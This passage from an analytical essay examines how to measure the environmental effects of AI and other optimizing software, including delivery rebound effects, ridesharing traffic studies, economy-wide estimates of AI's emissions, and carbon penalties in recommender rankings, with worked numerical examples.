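Other software could have a far larger effect. If a program chose the site, and the company would otherwise have built somewhere else, the program's but-for effect on the neighbourhood is the whole increase. Its effect on the country could be close to zero, because the trucks would have polluted another neighbourhood instead. Satellite measurements of nitrogen dioxide can't show where the company would otherwise have built, so an investigator would need its planning records.

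Regulators can act before settling these shares. An electric van, for example, has no exhaust regardless of which program planned its route. George Washington University's *Warehousing Industry Increases Health-Harming Pollutants* calls for rules that bring more zero-emission vehicles into logistics, particularly to protect people who live near industrial hubs.

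## Rebound effects and changes across the whole economy

When a route planner makes delivery cheaper, customers may order more often. This rebound effect can cancel anything from a small part of the planner's savings to more than all of them, and UPS's estimate for ORION leaves it out.

### How to calculate a rebound

The rebound is the share of an expected saving that does not happen:

$$R = 1 - \frac{\text{actual saving}}{\text{expected saving}}$$

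Suppose a carrier's vans drive 1,000,000 kilometres a year, and new routing software cuts the distance per parcel by 10%. With the same number of parcels, the vans would drive 900,000 kilometres, so the expected saving is 100,000 kilometres. But if the carrier lowers its prices and customers send 4% more parcels, the vans drive 936,000 kilometres. The actual saving is then 64,000 kilometres, and the rebound is 36% of the expected saving.

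If the software cuts the distance per parcel by a share s, and the number of parcels grows by a share g, then

$$R = \frac{g\,(1-s)}{s}$$

The rebound reaches 100% when g equals s/(1 − s), or about 11% in this example. If the number of parcels grows by more than that, the vans drive further than they did before the upgrade.

The formula assigns each extra parcel the average distance per parcel. In practice, many extra parcels go to streets where a van already stops. If each extra parcel adds half the average distance, 4% more parcels add 18,000 kilometres instead of 36,000, and the rebound is 18%.

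A rebound above 100% is known as Jevons' paradox, after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed in the 1860s that British industry burned more coal as its engines became more efficient. *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects* (Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford, 2025) applies the idea to AI. It notes that NVIDIA shipped 3.7 million AI processors in 2024, over a million more than in 2023, even though the hardware had become more efficient. Demand therefore grew faster than efficiency could offset, but this doesn't show that efficiency caused the growth, since people might have wanted more AI anyway. The paper also acknowledges that similar warnings about computing in the early 2000s did not come true.

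### Direct, indirect and economy-wide rebound

A direct rebound is extra use of the service that became more efficient, such as additional parcel deliveries. An indirect rebound occurs when people spend the money they save on something else. Economy-wide rebounds come from changes in prices and industries, as when cheap delivery leads shops to close branches and build warehouses.

Luccioni and colleagues add time rebounds, in which people use the time they save for another activity that pollutes. A navigation app that saves a commuter ten minutes a day might make a more distant home seem acceptable. They also list "induction" effects, with targeted advertising and Amazon's recommender as examples.

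The rebound formula doesn't fit the extra consumption a recommender causes, because a recommender built to sell more has no expected saving to divide by. The earlier formula for recommenders, which subtracts displaced purchases from incremental ones, works better for that case.

### What a life cycle assessment leaves out

A standard life cycle assessment (LCA) cannot detect a rebound, because it fixes the amount of service in advance. It would show that the new software reduces driving by 10% per parcel even if the carrier's business doubled. As in the earlier jacket example, the investigator needs other evidence of how many more parcels customers send.

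Economists estimate this with a price elasticity, the percentage change in demand for each 1% change in price. Suppose the carrier's deliveries cost $2 million a year, and half of that is for driving, at $1 a kilometre. Cutting the distance by 10% saves $100,000, or 5% of the total cost. If the carrier passes all of the saving on to customers, and demand has an elasticity of 0.8 (ignoring the minus sign), the number of parcels rises by 4%. The total distance would rise only if the elasticity exceeded about 2.2. If the carrier keeps the saving as profit, its prices stay the same and this direct rebound does not occur.

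Household spending data help with the indirect rebound. With 4% more parcels, the deliveries cost $1,976,000, so customers have $24,000 left to spend elsewhere. If other goods and services cause 0.25 kilograms of emissions per dollar, that spending adds 6 tonnes. At 250 grams per van kilometre, the full account is:

| Change | Emissions (tonnes) |
|---|---|
| Shorter routes, same parcels | −25 |
| Additional parcels | +9 |
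| Other spending by customers | +6 |
| Net change | −10 |

The combined rebound is 60%. The table leaves out the footprint of the products in the parcels, which could matter more than the driving. At 0.8 kilometres per parcel, the carrier originally delivered 1.25 million parcels, and the 4% increase adds another 50,000. If only 1,000 of these contained a product with a footprint of 10 kilograms that replaced no other purchase, they would cancel the remaining 10-tonne saving.

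Indirect rebounds depend on how people spend the money they save. In MIT Sloan's *Will AI derail global climate goals?* (2026), MIT Sloan professor John Sterman gives the example of an electric car, which can save a household thousands of dollars a year. Many of the students and executives he presents this to say they would spend the savings on more things or a family trip to Disney World. The trip can cause more emissions than the car avoids. Meshulam (2024) raises the same possibility for carsharing, and adds that shared cars might increase emissions from households that previously had no car.

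Average spending data may not predict how people use an unexpected saving, and they cover only the customers' spending. Some of the money that customers save used to go to drivers and fuel suppliers, who now have less to spend. If the drivers find other work, the economy produces more in total and the estimate of 6 tonnes may be about right. If they don't, their lower spending offsets much of the customers' extra spending.

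Following these changes through every industry requires an economy-wide model. Input-output analysis uses tables of what industries buy from one another and holds each industry's mix of inputs fixed. A general equilibrium model usually starts from similar tables but lets households and firms change what they buy as prices adjust, until supply matches demand in every market.

The oil market shows why this matters. If software helps one company to pump 100 more barrels, the price falls slightly, so buyers use more oil and other producers pump less. The net increase is

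$$\Delta Q = 100 \times \frac{\varepsilon_d}{\varepsilon_d + \varepsilon_s}$$

barrels, where ε_d and ε_s measure how strongly demand and supply respond to price. If they respond equally, total output rises by 50 barrels. The earlier estimate of 6.7 million tonnes for Microsoft's work with XTO Energy would then fall to about 3.4 million.

### Shared taxis and the traffic they did not remove

Early research on shared rides held demand fixed, much as an LCA does. Santi, Resta and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying the benefits of vehicle pooling with shareability networks*, used records of 150 million taxi trips in Manhattan in 2011 to calculate how much sharing rides could reduce driving.

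They represented each trip as a point in a network and joined two points if one taxi could serve both trips without delaying either passenger by more than a set limit. An algorithm then chose the pairs that saved the most travel time, using each trip only once. With a limit of five minutes and advance knowledge of every trip, sharing saved 40% of total travel time. A more realistic version, which matched only trips starting within a minute of each other, saved 32%. These figures fall to about 30% and 24% if the total includes the time taxis drive empty, which sharing might not reduce.

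Santi and colleagues calculated how much driving the same trips would require with sharing, but did not model how many trips people would take once sharing made taxis cheaper. They expected demand to respond, and hoped the system would be "able to generate increased demand", perhaps with more vehicles than before. If sharing reduced driving by 24%, an increase of about 32% in trips would return total taxi traffic to its original level, assuming the new trips resembled the old ones.

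*How Driverless Cars Will Transform Cities*, a popular article in Scientific American by members of the project, went further. It suggested that a city combining shared cars and shared rides might need only 20% of its current cars, though it called such reductions theoretical. Another MIT study concluded that vehicles carrying up to ten passengers could replace 85% of New York's taxis. In response, Streetsblog USA's *No, Giant Shared Ubers Aren’t About to Solve City Traffic Problems* (2017) asked whether shared rides would reduce traffic or lead more people to hire cars.

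Carlo Ratti, who co-wrote the 2013 paper, later revised his view. His laboratory had worked with Uber on Uber Pool, a ride-sharing service. In a 2023 newspaper article, he and John Rossant wrote that the research had been technically correct but had not allowed for changes in people's behaviour. Gizmodo's *Rideshares and robotaxis are making traffic worse* (2023) quotes their main figure, that Uber Pool added 2.6 miles for every mile of personal driving it removed. If both numbers are vehicle miles, the net increase is 1.6 miles for each mile removed. The San Francisco study described earlier implies a similar ratio, about 3.2 ride-hailing cars added for each non-ride-hailing car removed, although it covers all ride-hailing.

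This reversal is easy to overstate. *Autonomous vehicles were supposed to cut traffic* reports that two of the original researchers backed away from their conclusions, but one of them, Rossant, was not an author of the paper. The calculation for fixed trips is still valid. Ratti gave up only the prediction about city traffic that he and others had drawn from it.

Later models of ridesharing include some of the missing behaviour. *Appraising the environmental benefits of ride-sharing* starts from the simple expectation that carrying 50% more people per car would cut carbon dioxide emissions by 33%, since the same passengers would need a third fewer cars. A related study of the Paris region, *Substantial rebound effects in urban ridesharing*, adds four responses: drivers take fewer detours to avoid congestion, people travel further, some move further from the centre, and passengers switch from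 public transport, walking and cycling.

Together these responses cancel 68 to 77% of the expected reduction in emissions. Most of the loss comes from people switching to cars. The same rebound would shrink the 33% reduction to 8 to 11%, if it applied there. The Paris model represents ridesharing in a simplified way, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the rebound remained substantial when the researchers varied their assumptions. They also tested better public transport, less road space and more expensive driving as ways to limit the rebound.

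Policy can change the result considerably. *Ridesharing services and urban transport CO2 emissions* (Tikoudis, García Bouyssou and colleagues, 2021) simulated 247 cities and found that ridesharing with substantial policy support would reduce passenger transport emissions in 2050 by an average of 6.3%.

Forecasts now tend to show driverless cars increasing the miles driven, unlike the early work on shared taxis. Nordqvist (2026), in *Self-driving vehicles could widen access while adding traffic*, reports on a review of 195 estimates from 26 articles that found an average increase of 5.95%. This figure averages research estimates and does not measure actual traffic.

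### AI in fossil fuel and renewable energy

In a study published in *npj Climate Action* in August 2026, Will Alpine, Holly Alpine, Nathan Geldner and Maksym Chepeliev used an economy-wide model to estimate that AI would add 0.47 to 1.8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year if both fossil fuel and renewable energy producers used it. This is 1.2 to 4.8% of the world's energy-related emissions in 2024.

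According to Inside Climate News' *AI Applications for Oil and Gas Companies Worsen Climate Pollution*, researchers converted data and forecasts about AI into "productivity shocks", which represent how much AI improves each industry. They varied adoption from none to heavy use and adjusted the results to match the International Energy Agency's projections for 2035. A model then calculated how production and emissions would respond.

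According to Axios' *AI could help unlock more oil — and emissions*, emissions fell in the 64 scenarios only when AI did not make fossil fuel production more productive. To keep emissions level, renewable energy would need a productivity gain four to five times that of oil and gas. Holly Alpine gives two reasons for this difference in Scotten (2026), *The Hidden AI Carbon Emissions That Aren’t Being Counted*: fossil fuels supply far more energy, so the same percentage gain has a larger effect, and slow permitting holds back renewable projects, a problem AI would not fix.

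The productivity gains are inputs to the model, so the study cannot show that AI produced them. Grist's *AI could help fossil fuel companies create more emissions* reports that the researchers drew on oil and gas companies' own accounts of their AI tools' results. Such accounts can have the baseline problems described earlier. For example, Devon Energy reported a 25% improvement in production after it adopted machine learning, but new wells or equipment could have contributed. If the true gains are half as large as the researchers assumed, the extra emissions will be much smaller.

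Will and Holly Alpine also have a stake in the subject. They left Microsoft over its work with oil companies and founded the Enabled Emissions Campaign, which presses technology companies to take responsibility for the emissions such work enables. Their stake is a reason to check their inputs, but it does not make the model wrong. Jon Koomey, an energy researcher who was not involved in the study, told Wired, which first published the Grist story, that it was a credible attempt. He cautioned that nobody yet knows how AI's effects will balance out.

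The study covers a limited set of effects. Common Dreams quotes the researchers acknowledging that AI can also prevent some fossil fuel emissions, for example by detecting methane leaks. Axios notes that the model does not estimate whether AI might speed up breakthroughs such as fusion or long-term energy storage. Michael Lazarus, who advised the researchers, said he did not know how anyone could model that.

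### Estimates of large savings

*Green and Intelligent* (Nicholas Stern and co-authors, 2025) gives a much more optimistic estimate. It finds that AI could cut emissions by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year by 2035 in power, transport and food, which together cause about half of global emissions. LSE, Stern's university, says these cuts would outweigh the emissions from powering data centres.

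The estimate depends on people using AI effectively for these purposes. In the power sector, AI would raise the output of existing solar panels and wind turbines by as much as 20%. In food, it would help adoption of alternative proteins, such as plant-based meat, reach 27 to 50% in the most ambitious scenario, compared with 8 to 14% under business as usual. Food companies could use AI to develop better products, but people would still have to choose them over meat.

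Stern himself warns that, without active public policy, companies may have little commercial incentive to use AI in these ways. The 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes are therefore better read as a potential saving than as a forecast. The comparison with data centres also does not show how much of the saving would remain if AI increased consumption.

### When AI makes the economy grow faster

Ye, Tol and Wang (2026) include that growth in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*. They added AI to DICE, a widely used model that links the economy, emissions and climate damage. Their main projections assume weak climate policy, with an average global carbon price that rises by 2.5% a year, from $6 a tonne in 2020 to about $43 in 2100.

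In the first of two scenarios, AI affects growth about as much as earlier computers and communications technology did, and income per person grows by about 2.1% a year in the second half of the century. Without AI, growth would slow to 1.8% by 2100. In the second scenario, AI has an effect like the Industrial Revolution's, and growth reaches 4.1%.

Annual emissions in 2100 are 61.8 billion tonnes without AI, 76.2 billion in the first future and 111.1 billion in the second. AI adds 0.1°C of warming in the first future and 0.8°C in the second. In the first future, wider economic changes add 12.8 billion tonnes to annual emissions and computing adds 9.9 billion. The total rises by only 14.4 billion tonnes, which implies that useful applications of AI cut emissions by about 8.3 billion tonnes.

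Ye and colleagues expect growth and computing to outweigh the kind of savings that Stern and co-authors describe, though they do not dismiss those savings. To prevent AI from raising emissions, its applications would have to cut emissions per dollar of world output by about 28% in the first future and 90% in the second.

Total emissions in the second future depend heavily on computing, which adds 40.4 billion tonnes in 2100, almost twice as much as the wider economy adds. The model represents energy use through the carbon intensity of AI equipment instead of modelling power stations, and it assumes that this intensity is higher than that of other capital. If data centres moved to clean electricity faster than the model assumes, the total would be substantially lower.

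MIT Sloan describes a separate analysis by Sterman and Jennifer Turliuk, who used the climate simulator En-ROADS. They estimate that AI's own energy use will add about 0.1°C to warming by 2100, and that even a fourfold improvement in its energy efficiency would make little difference. They estimate a larger effect from economic growth, with expected warming rising from 3.3°C to 3.6°C if AI eventually makes the world economy 25% larger. Emissions per dollar of output would have to fall by 20% to offset that growth.

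### Why the totals disagree

The four analyses measure different things, so their results cannot simply be added or averaged.

| Analysis | What AI changes | Important assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpine and co-authors | Fossil fuel and renewable energy production | Reported productivity gains are real | 0.47 to 1.8 billion tonnes more a year |
| Stern and co-authors | Power, transport and food | People use AI effectively to cut emissions | 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes less a year by 2035 |
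| Ye and colleagues | Growth, computing, applications and adaptation | Climate policy stays weak | 14.4 or 49.3 billion tonnes more in 2100 |
| MIT Sloan | Size of the world economy | Output eventually grows by 25% | 0.3°C more warming by 2100 |

Alpine et al. and Stern et al. could both be right about the activities they examine. AI might help companies pump more oil and also help cities run cleaner transport. Subtracting one total from the other would still be a mistake, because both analyses include benefits to renewable energy.

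The two analyses that include economic growth differ more fundamentally from Stern's. A technology can reduce the emissions from each kilometre, meal or unit of electricity while total emissions rise, just as the delivery vans can drive less per parcel while their total distance grows. Whether this happens across the world economy depends on how much growth AI causes and how quickly emissions per dollar fall, and nobody has measured either.

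Climate policy affects all four results. If governments enforced a firm limit on total emissions, faster growth would raise the cost of meeting the limit instead of raising emissions. Sterman and Turliuk conclude that strong policy could still keep warming below 2°C. The increases in the table are therefore forecasts of AI's effects under particular policies, so they are poor evidence about AI in general.

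### From a world total to one optimizer

None of these totals can show how much pollution a particular recommender, route planner or oilfield program causes, because the models represent AI as a productivity gain or a stock of equipment across whole industries, with no separate entry for individual systems. Dividing the 1.8 billion tonnes among oil companies' programs would not show what would happen if one company switched its program off.

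Market responses make an algorithm's physical effects harder to measure. If one oil company stops using its software and pumps 100 fewer barrels, the price rises slightly and other producers replace some of those barrels. If every company stops at once, producers cannot replace the lost oil in the same way. The effects of each company stopping alone therefore may not add up to the effect of all of them stopping together.

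Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025), in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, reach a compatible conclusion from a literature review and six interviews. They describe systemic environmental risks as emergent, meaning that the risks arise from AI's integration into society and infrastructure. They say that estimates of the size of these risks are uncertain. The impact of a given system depends on where and how people use it.

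An investigator can instead start by measuring what one system changes, then use elasticities to estimate the wider response. But the result will usually be too small to check against world totals. For example, the delivery company's net saving of 10 tonnes is about one part in four billion of the world's energy-related emissions.

The direct rebound is much easier to test. The carrier could install the new planner everywhere but lower its prices in only some regions, then compare parcel growth between the two groups. If parcel growth normally has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points across regions, about 25 regions in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a 4% increase.

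The carrier would also need to find out where the extra parcels came from. If rival carriers would otherwise have delivered three-quarters of them over similar distances, only a quarter would add to total driving. The rebound would then be 9% instead of 36%, even though the carrier's own records would be the same.

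## Putting the measurements into the objective

Once a shop or carrier has measured the harm its system causes, it can build the result into the system's objective. The most direct way is to subtract a penalty from the score of each option:

$$\text{score} = \text{relevance} - \lambda \times \text{estimated harm}$$

Relevance is the recommender's prediction of how well a product suits a customer, and λ sets how much relevance the shop will give up to avoid one unit of harm. When λ is zero, the system works as it did before.

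### Where the evidence can enter

A shop can apply the penalty while training the recommender, or afterward by re-ranking its results. In re-ranking, the recommender picks perhaps 100 products for a customer, and a short program reorders them using the penalty. Re-ranking avoids retraining, but it can promote only products already on the shortlist.

A hard limit removes every option above a threshold, however relevant. Limits work best for harms that an operator can count directly. For example, *Advancing Sustainability via Recommender Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes travel recommenders that account for how many visitors each place can hold.

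In a route planner, the penalty becomes part of each road's weight. If driving along a road takes time t and does harm h, its weight is t + λh, and the planner minimizes the total weight of the route. Adding 90 seconds to the weight of a street outside a school keeps vans off it unless using it would save them more than 90 seconds. Google's experiment in ten cities changed road weights in a similar way to relieve bottlenecks.

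A company can also leave the objective alone and audit the system periodically. Managers then decide whether the results justify a change.

| Method | Data needed | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty during training | A footprint for every product | At each retraining |
| Re-ranking | A footprint for every shortlisted product | Whenever a product or supplier changes |
| Hard limit | Accurate figures near the threshold, or a running total | Continuously, if the limit applies to a total |
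| Changed road cost | Traffic, emissions and nearby residents for each road | Every few minutes for traffic, yearly for residents |
| Audit | A comparison group, and the footprints of goods sold and returned | Once or twice a year |

An audit can use much rougher footprint estimates than a re-ranker can. If the estimates for individual products have random errors of about 10 kilograms, the average over 10,000 different products will be wrong by only about 0.1 kilograms. A re-ranker compares individual products, so their errors don't cancel out. Averaging doesn't help either method if the estimates are all too low or all too high.

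### How a wrong footprint changes a ranking

Suppose jacket A has a relevance of 0.80 and a footprint of 12 kilograms, while jacket B has a relevance of 0.76 and a footprint of 4 kilograms. B ranks higher when

$$0.76 - 4\lambda > 0.80 - 12\lambda$$

which means that λ has to exceed 0.005 per kilogram. At λ = 0.01, A scores 0.68 and B scores 0.72. Each customer who buys B instead of A then saves 8 kilograms of emissions.

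This saving depends on accurate footprint estimates. If B's true footprint is 12 kilograms, the ranking stays the same but switching saves nothing. If it is 15 kilograms, every switch adds 3 kilograms. If the shop underestimates A's footprint as 7 kilograms instead of 12, A scores 0.73 and stays on top, so the shop misses the saving.

Errors of this size are common. *Eco-Amazon* (Spillo, De Filippo and colleagues, 2026) tested two language models' footprint estimates for 159 products whose manufacturers had published figures. The more accurate model, GPT-o3-mini, was wrong by an average of 7.6 kilograms for clothing, 48 for electronics and 103 for home and kitchen goods. If the errors for the two jackets were independent and normally distributed, with the average size found for clothing, B would actually have the larger footprint more than a quarter of the time. The risk is probably lower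 for light products, whose errors tend to be smaller.

In the published examples, GPT-o3-mini's estimates rank a table and a desk in the wrong order. It estimated 182.5 kilograms for the table and 97 for the desk, but the official figures are 66.9 and 101. A shop that relied on the estimates and promoted the desk over the table would expect to save about 85 kilograms each time a customer switched, but would actually add about 34.

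Spillo and colleagues argue that the order of the estimates matters more than their exact values. They report rank correlations of 0.76 to 0.96 for this model, but they rescaled these to run from 0 to 1, so a random order would score about 0.5. On the usual scale from −1 to 1, the correlation is about 0.51 for clothing and 0.93 for electronics. For one pair of jeans, the model gave the exact official figure, perhaps because the figure was in its training data. Spillo and colleagues see no problem with this, since a memorized footprint is still correct. But most products have no official figure to memorize, so the test may overstate the accuracy of the estimates for the rest of the catalogue.

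### Experiments with recipes and Amazon products

Kalisvaart and colleagues tested re-ranking on their recipe data. They converted each recipe's emissions to a greenness score from 0 to 5 and combined it with the predicted rating:

$$\text{utility} = \alpha \times \text{predicted rating} + (1-\alpha) \times \text{greenness}$$

The accuracy measure was NDCG, a score of up to 1 that is higher when the most relevant items are near the top of the list. The greenness measure was similar. With a standard algorithm, lists of 20 recipes and α = 0.6, greenness rose by 72.6% and accuracy fell by 2.7%.

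The 2.7% loss of accuracy removes more than a quarter of the algorithm's advantage over a random order. Most ratings in the data are five stars, so even a random order scores 0.86, compared with 0.95 for the algorithm. The loss is about 0.026. The greenness gain is hard to interpret because the score is a transformed value, not the number of kilograms saved.

*Trading Engagement for Sustainability*, published in June 2026, reports its results in kilograms. It uses Amazon reviews of 72,000 products in three categories: electronics, home and kitchen, and sports and outdoors. Almost none of these products have published footprints, so the researchers estimated them with a small language model. For each product, they gave the model five examples from the Carbon Catalogue, a collection of 866 products with life cycle assessments, choosing those with the most similar descriptions.

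Three recommenders each picked 100 products per user, and a re-ranker chose the final ten. The researchers treated a review as a sign of interest, hid one reviewed product per user, and measured how high it ranked in the new list. They then looked for the largest cut in the average footprint that lowered this accuracy score by no more than 5%.

Two of the recommenders allowed cuts of roughly 70 to 86% in all three categories. The third, NeuMF, allowed more than 80% for home and kitchen goods but only 7.6% for electronics. NeuMF was the most accurate recommender before re-ranking, and its scores differed more between products, so the re-ranker could change the order less without losing accuracy.

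A value of λ from one study means little in another. Here the researchers rescaled footprints so that the largest in the catalogue counted as 1, and weighted relevance by 1 − λ. If the largest footprint were 10,000 kilograms, the upper limit they set for estimates, the 8-kilogram difference between the two jackets would shrink to 0.0008. Jacket B would then rank higher only if λ exceeded 0.98. With this scale, moderate values of λ mainly lower the ranking of products with very large footprints and hardly affect the choice between two jackets.

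Spillo and colleagues ran a similar test on nearly 50,000 Amazon products. In their greenest setting, the average footprint of recommended items was 11 to 12 kilograms for home and kitchen goods and 6 to 7 for electronics. Without re-ranking, the average reached 20 to 23.5 kilograms. They describe the loss of accuracy as small.

All three experiments used existing records, so no customer saw the new lists. They show that re-ranking can change what a shop displays with a modest loss of predicted relevance. A test with real customers is needed to learn whether they would buy the promoted products and what they would have bought otherwise.

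### Selecting the largest underestimates

Both Amazon experiments also measured success with the same estimates that the re-ranker minimized. This makes the savings look larger than they are. Suppose 100 products all have a true footprint of 10 kilograms, but the estimates are 5 kilograms for half of them and 15 for the other half. A re-ranker fills the lists with the products that have low estimates. The reported average falls from 10 kilograms to 5, but true emissions do not change.

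Real estimates contain some information, so part of the reported saving should be genuine. In *Trading Engagement for Sustainability*, the rank correlation between estimated and true footprints was 0.52 on products from the Carbon Catalogue, and half the estimates were wrong by at least 58.6 kilograms. If the ordinary correlation were also about 0.5, and estimated and true footprints had the same variance, a predicted saving of 10 kilograms would correspond to a true saving of about 5. The catalogue test included products with footprints of up to 10,000 kilograms, and large differences between products are easier to detect than small ones, so the correlation may be weaker among close substitutes, such as two shirts.

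A simple average of the five similar products ranked the catalogue better than the language model did, with a correlation of 0.73. The researchers still chose the language model because its estimates were closer in kilograms. Newer language models may be better at both ranking and estimating, but a product title often doesn't include which factory made the product or what energy it used.

Sellers would have reasons to exploit these weaknesses. An estimator that relies on titles and descriptions might give a product a lower figure because its seller calls it "compact" or "recycled", even if the factory changed nothing. And if a shop promotes everything below a threshold of 10 kilograms, a manufacturer whose product comes out at 10.3 has a strong reason to look for a more favourable calculation.

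A shop can limit both problems by checking the products that moved up most, since underestimates will be concentrated there. It could commission a full life cycle assessment for a random sample of those products and compare the results with the estimates. Checking a random sample of the whole catalogue would miss much of the bias.

### Lower averages and higher totals

Even if the footprint estimates were perfect, re-ranking might not reduce emissions, because a greener list can still raise the total if it leads customers to buy more.

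A greener product may also fail to do the same job as the one it replaces. A re-ranker can lower the average footprint of a kitchen list by showing a spatula instead of a blender, but someone who needs a blender will search for one anyway, and may buy the spatula as well. Life cycle assessment compares products that provide the same service, but the Amazon experiments did not require this. *Trading Engagement for Sustainability* suggests that large cuts were possible in home and kitchen goods because the category has many low-carbon substitutes of similar utility. Lists that mixed very different products could also produce such cuts.

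*Sustainability Evaluation Metrics for Recommender Systems* proposes several other measures besides the average footprint. One is the share of recommended items with an environmental label, which also takes no account of how much people buy. Another compares energy use with and without a recommender:

$$\text{saving} = \frac{E_{\text{baseline}} - E_{\text{with recommender}}}{E_{\text{baseline}}}$$

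This is closer to what an investigator needs, because it can cover a household's total use. But the result depends on the baseline.

A field experiment shows how the average footprint per customer and the total footprint can diverge. *Got Beef with Beef?* (Ho and Page, 2025) reports a trial run with HelloFresh, a company that delivers ingredients for home-cooked meals. For eight weeks in 2022, randomly selected customers among the 234,511 in the trial saw carbon labels on their menus. The labels reduced the weekly footprint of a customer's meals by 0.6%, or 0.075 kilograms, mainly because people ordered less beef. They also increased customer retention by 1.1% and profit by 0.9%, although the evidence for the profit increase is weaker.

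Ho and Page calculate that showing labels to everyone in the trial would save about 17.6 tonnes a week. They multiply the saving per customer by a fixed number of customers. If the extra customers ordered the same meals as everyone else, the company's total footprint would rise by about 0.5%, since 1.011 × 0.994 is about 1.005. Total emissions from food could still fall, because those customers would otherwise have eaten something else, but HelloFresh cannot tell from its records what that would have been.

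### Shopping assistants and the behaviour they assume

Some designs give shoppers information without changing the ranking. *SEER* (Islam, Proma and colleagues, 2022) proposed environmental ratings and explanations for products in online shops, and estimated that these could save 2.88 million tonnes of carbon emissions a year in the United States, or about 9 kilograms per American. The estimate is not absurdly large, since the HelloFresh labels would save about 4 kilograms per customer a year if their average effect lasted. But that effect peaked in the fourth week and had almost vanished by the eighth. *SEER* also found that online shoppers who say they care about the environment often do not buy accordingly.

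An assistant that chats with shoppers also has a carbon footprint. Kalisvaart and colleagues use a figure of 5 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent for an average visit to a shopping site. Suppose an assistant emits another 5 grams per conversation. The table shows what might happen over 10,000 conversations about the two jackets.

| Effect of the assistant | Emissions (kg) |
|---|---|
| Computing | +50 |
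| 1% of shoppers buy jacket B instead of A | −800 |
| 2% buy jacket B in addition to what they would have bought | +800 |
| Net change | +50 |

The computing has a small effect. Without the extra purchases, the assistant would save 750 kilograms, fifteen times its own footprint. Whether the assistant helps the climate depends on the two percentages, so the developer has to measure both. A survey that asks users whether the assistant led them to a greener product would measure only the first.

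Developers can try to limit extra purchases by changing the assistant's goal. *EnRoute* (2026) describes an app for lower-carbon fashion and transport choices. The app began by tracking emissions, then aimed to help people buy better, and finally aimed to help them buy less. Features based on clothes people already owned were among the most promising, though the evaluations are preliminary. A shop that earns money from sales also has little reason to adopt the goal of helping people buy less.

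The order of a list may influence choices more than labels do. *Choice architecture promotes sustainable choices in online food-delivery apps* (Lohmann, Gsottbauer and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized trial with 4,008 people on a website that imitated a food-delivery app. Some participants saw carbon labels, some saw a meat tax, and some saw the restaurants and dishes with the lowest footprints first. Only the reordering significantly reduced the average footprint of the meals. This supports re-ranking, at least for people who have already decided to order a meal. The trial could not show whether re-ranking would lead people to order more often.

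Adding a greener option to a ride-hailing app can lead people to choose rides over walking more often. In *Investigating the Effects of Eco-Friendly Service Options on Rebound Behavior in Ride-Hailing*, Zeqiri, Rietzler and Rukzio (2026) asked 75 people to choose between walking and a ride for ten imaginary trips of half a mile to two miles. People chose a ride for an average of 6.52 trips when the app offered only ordinary cars, and 6.88 when it also offered a greener car, marked with a leaf. Some participants described the greener car as a justification for not walking.

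About 62% of the rides in the second group used the greener car. If it emitted half as much as an ordinary car and all rides were the same length, the additional rides would reduce the emissions saving from 31% to 27%, a rebound of about 12%. If it emitted 95% as much, total emissions would rise. The choices were hypothetical, so real passengers might respond differently.

### Harm that moves outside the account

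*Carrot, stick, or both?* (Salvi, Russo and colleagues, 2025) tested different prices in four of the twelve cafeterias at EPFL, a Swiss university. When meat and fish dishes cost 2.50 francs more, emissions per meal at those four fell by 7.4%. But their sales also fell by 12.3%, while the other eight sold 14.9% more meals and their emissions per meal rose by 12.1%.

The four cafeterias normally made about half of all sales. If each group started with 100 meals at 1.64 kilograms, total emissions would rise from 328 to about 344 kilograms. The increase is uncertain, partly because menus at the eight cafeterias changed from week to week. Still, measurements from only the four would show a clear success. A recommender that sends customers who prefer heavy products to another shop could produce the same misleading result.

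Penalizing one pollutant can also increase another. A dispatch system that penalizes only carbon dioxide may favour an old diesel van over a petrol one because diesel engines use less fuel, even though the diesel emits more nitrogen dioxide. Adding a penalty for nitrogen dioxide solves this only if someone measures those emissions and decides how much they matter relative to carbon dioxide.

A penalty based on averages can lead to wrong decisions even when every figure is correct. *Shifting Consumers to Green Consumptions* (Han and Liang, 2025) describes a randomized test in which the travel agency Trip.com labelled the 20% of flights on each route with the lowest average emissions per seat. When a passenger switches to a labelled flight, emissions hardly change in the short run, because both planes fly anyway and one passenger's weight has little effect on the fuel they burn. The difference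 between the two flights' averages becomes a real saving if enough passengers switch for airlines to change their schedules or aircraft. A short test that credits each switch with that difference could therefore count reductions that have not yet happened.

Finally, the operator usually chooses the baseline, and a flattering one can make almost any re-ranker look successful. For example, a shop could compare the new list with a bestseller list full of heavy furniture. The earlier remedies apply here too. The shop can publish its baseline in advance and keep a random holdout group of customers at λ = 0.

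### Carbon and road prices

Governments can influence an optimizer without changing its objective by making pollution more expensive. A penalty in the objective works like a price that applies to only one system. If a relevance score of 1 is worth $5 in expected profit, a λ of 0.005 per kilogram is equivalent to a price of $25 per tonne. A carbon tax at that rate would add 30 cents to the cost of jacket A and 10 cents to the cost of jacket B.

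A tax has several advantages over a penalty. It applies whether the customer finds the jacket through a recommendation, a search or a shop window. Governments can charge it on fuel, so nobody has to estimate the footprint of every jacket or decide how much of a sale to attribute to the recommender. It also gives manufacturers a reason to use cleaner energy, even if no shopper notices the price difference.

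However, 20 cents is unlikely to change which jacket someone chooses. In the cafeteria experiment, the surcharge raised the vegetarian share of meals from 41% to 52% and cut emissions by about 0.12 kilograms per meal, which implies a saving of roughly 1.1 kilograms per person who switched. A price difference of 2.50 francs for 1.1 kilograms works out to about 2,300 francs per tonne. Salvi and colleagues also tested a 1.20-franc surcharge on meat and fish combined with a 1.20-franc discount on vegetarian meals, for which the same calculation gives about 900 francs per tonne. Both results imply that a carbon tax of $25 or even $100 a tonne would have little effect on what people order for lunch.

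The combined scheme reduced emissions per meal by 11.3% without a significant loss of customers, while the discount alone had no clear effect on emissions. Combining a surcharge with a discount may therefore shift less harm elsewhere than a surcharge alone. Taxes with gaps can fail as the surcharge did if buyers move to untaxed sellers or countries. They also place a heavier burden on poorer households unless the government returns some of the money.

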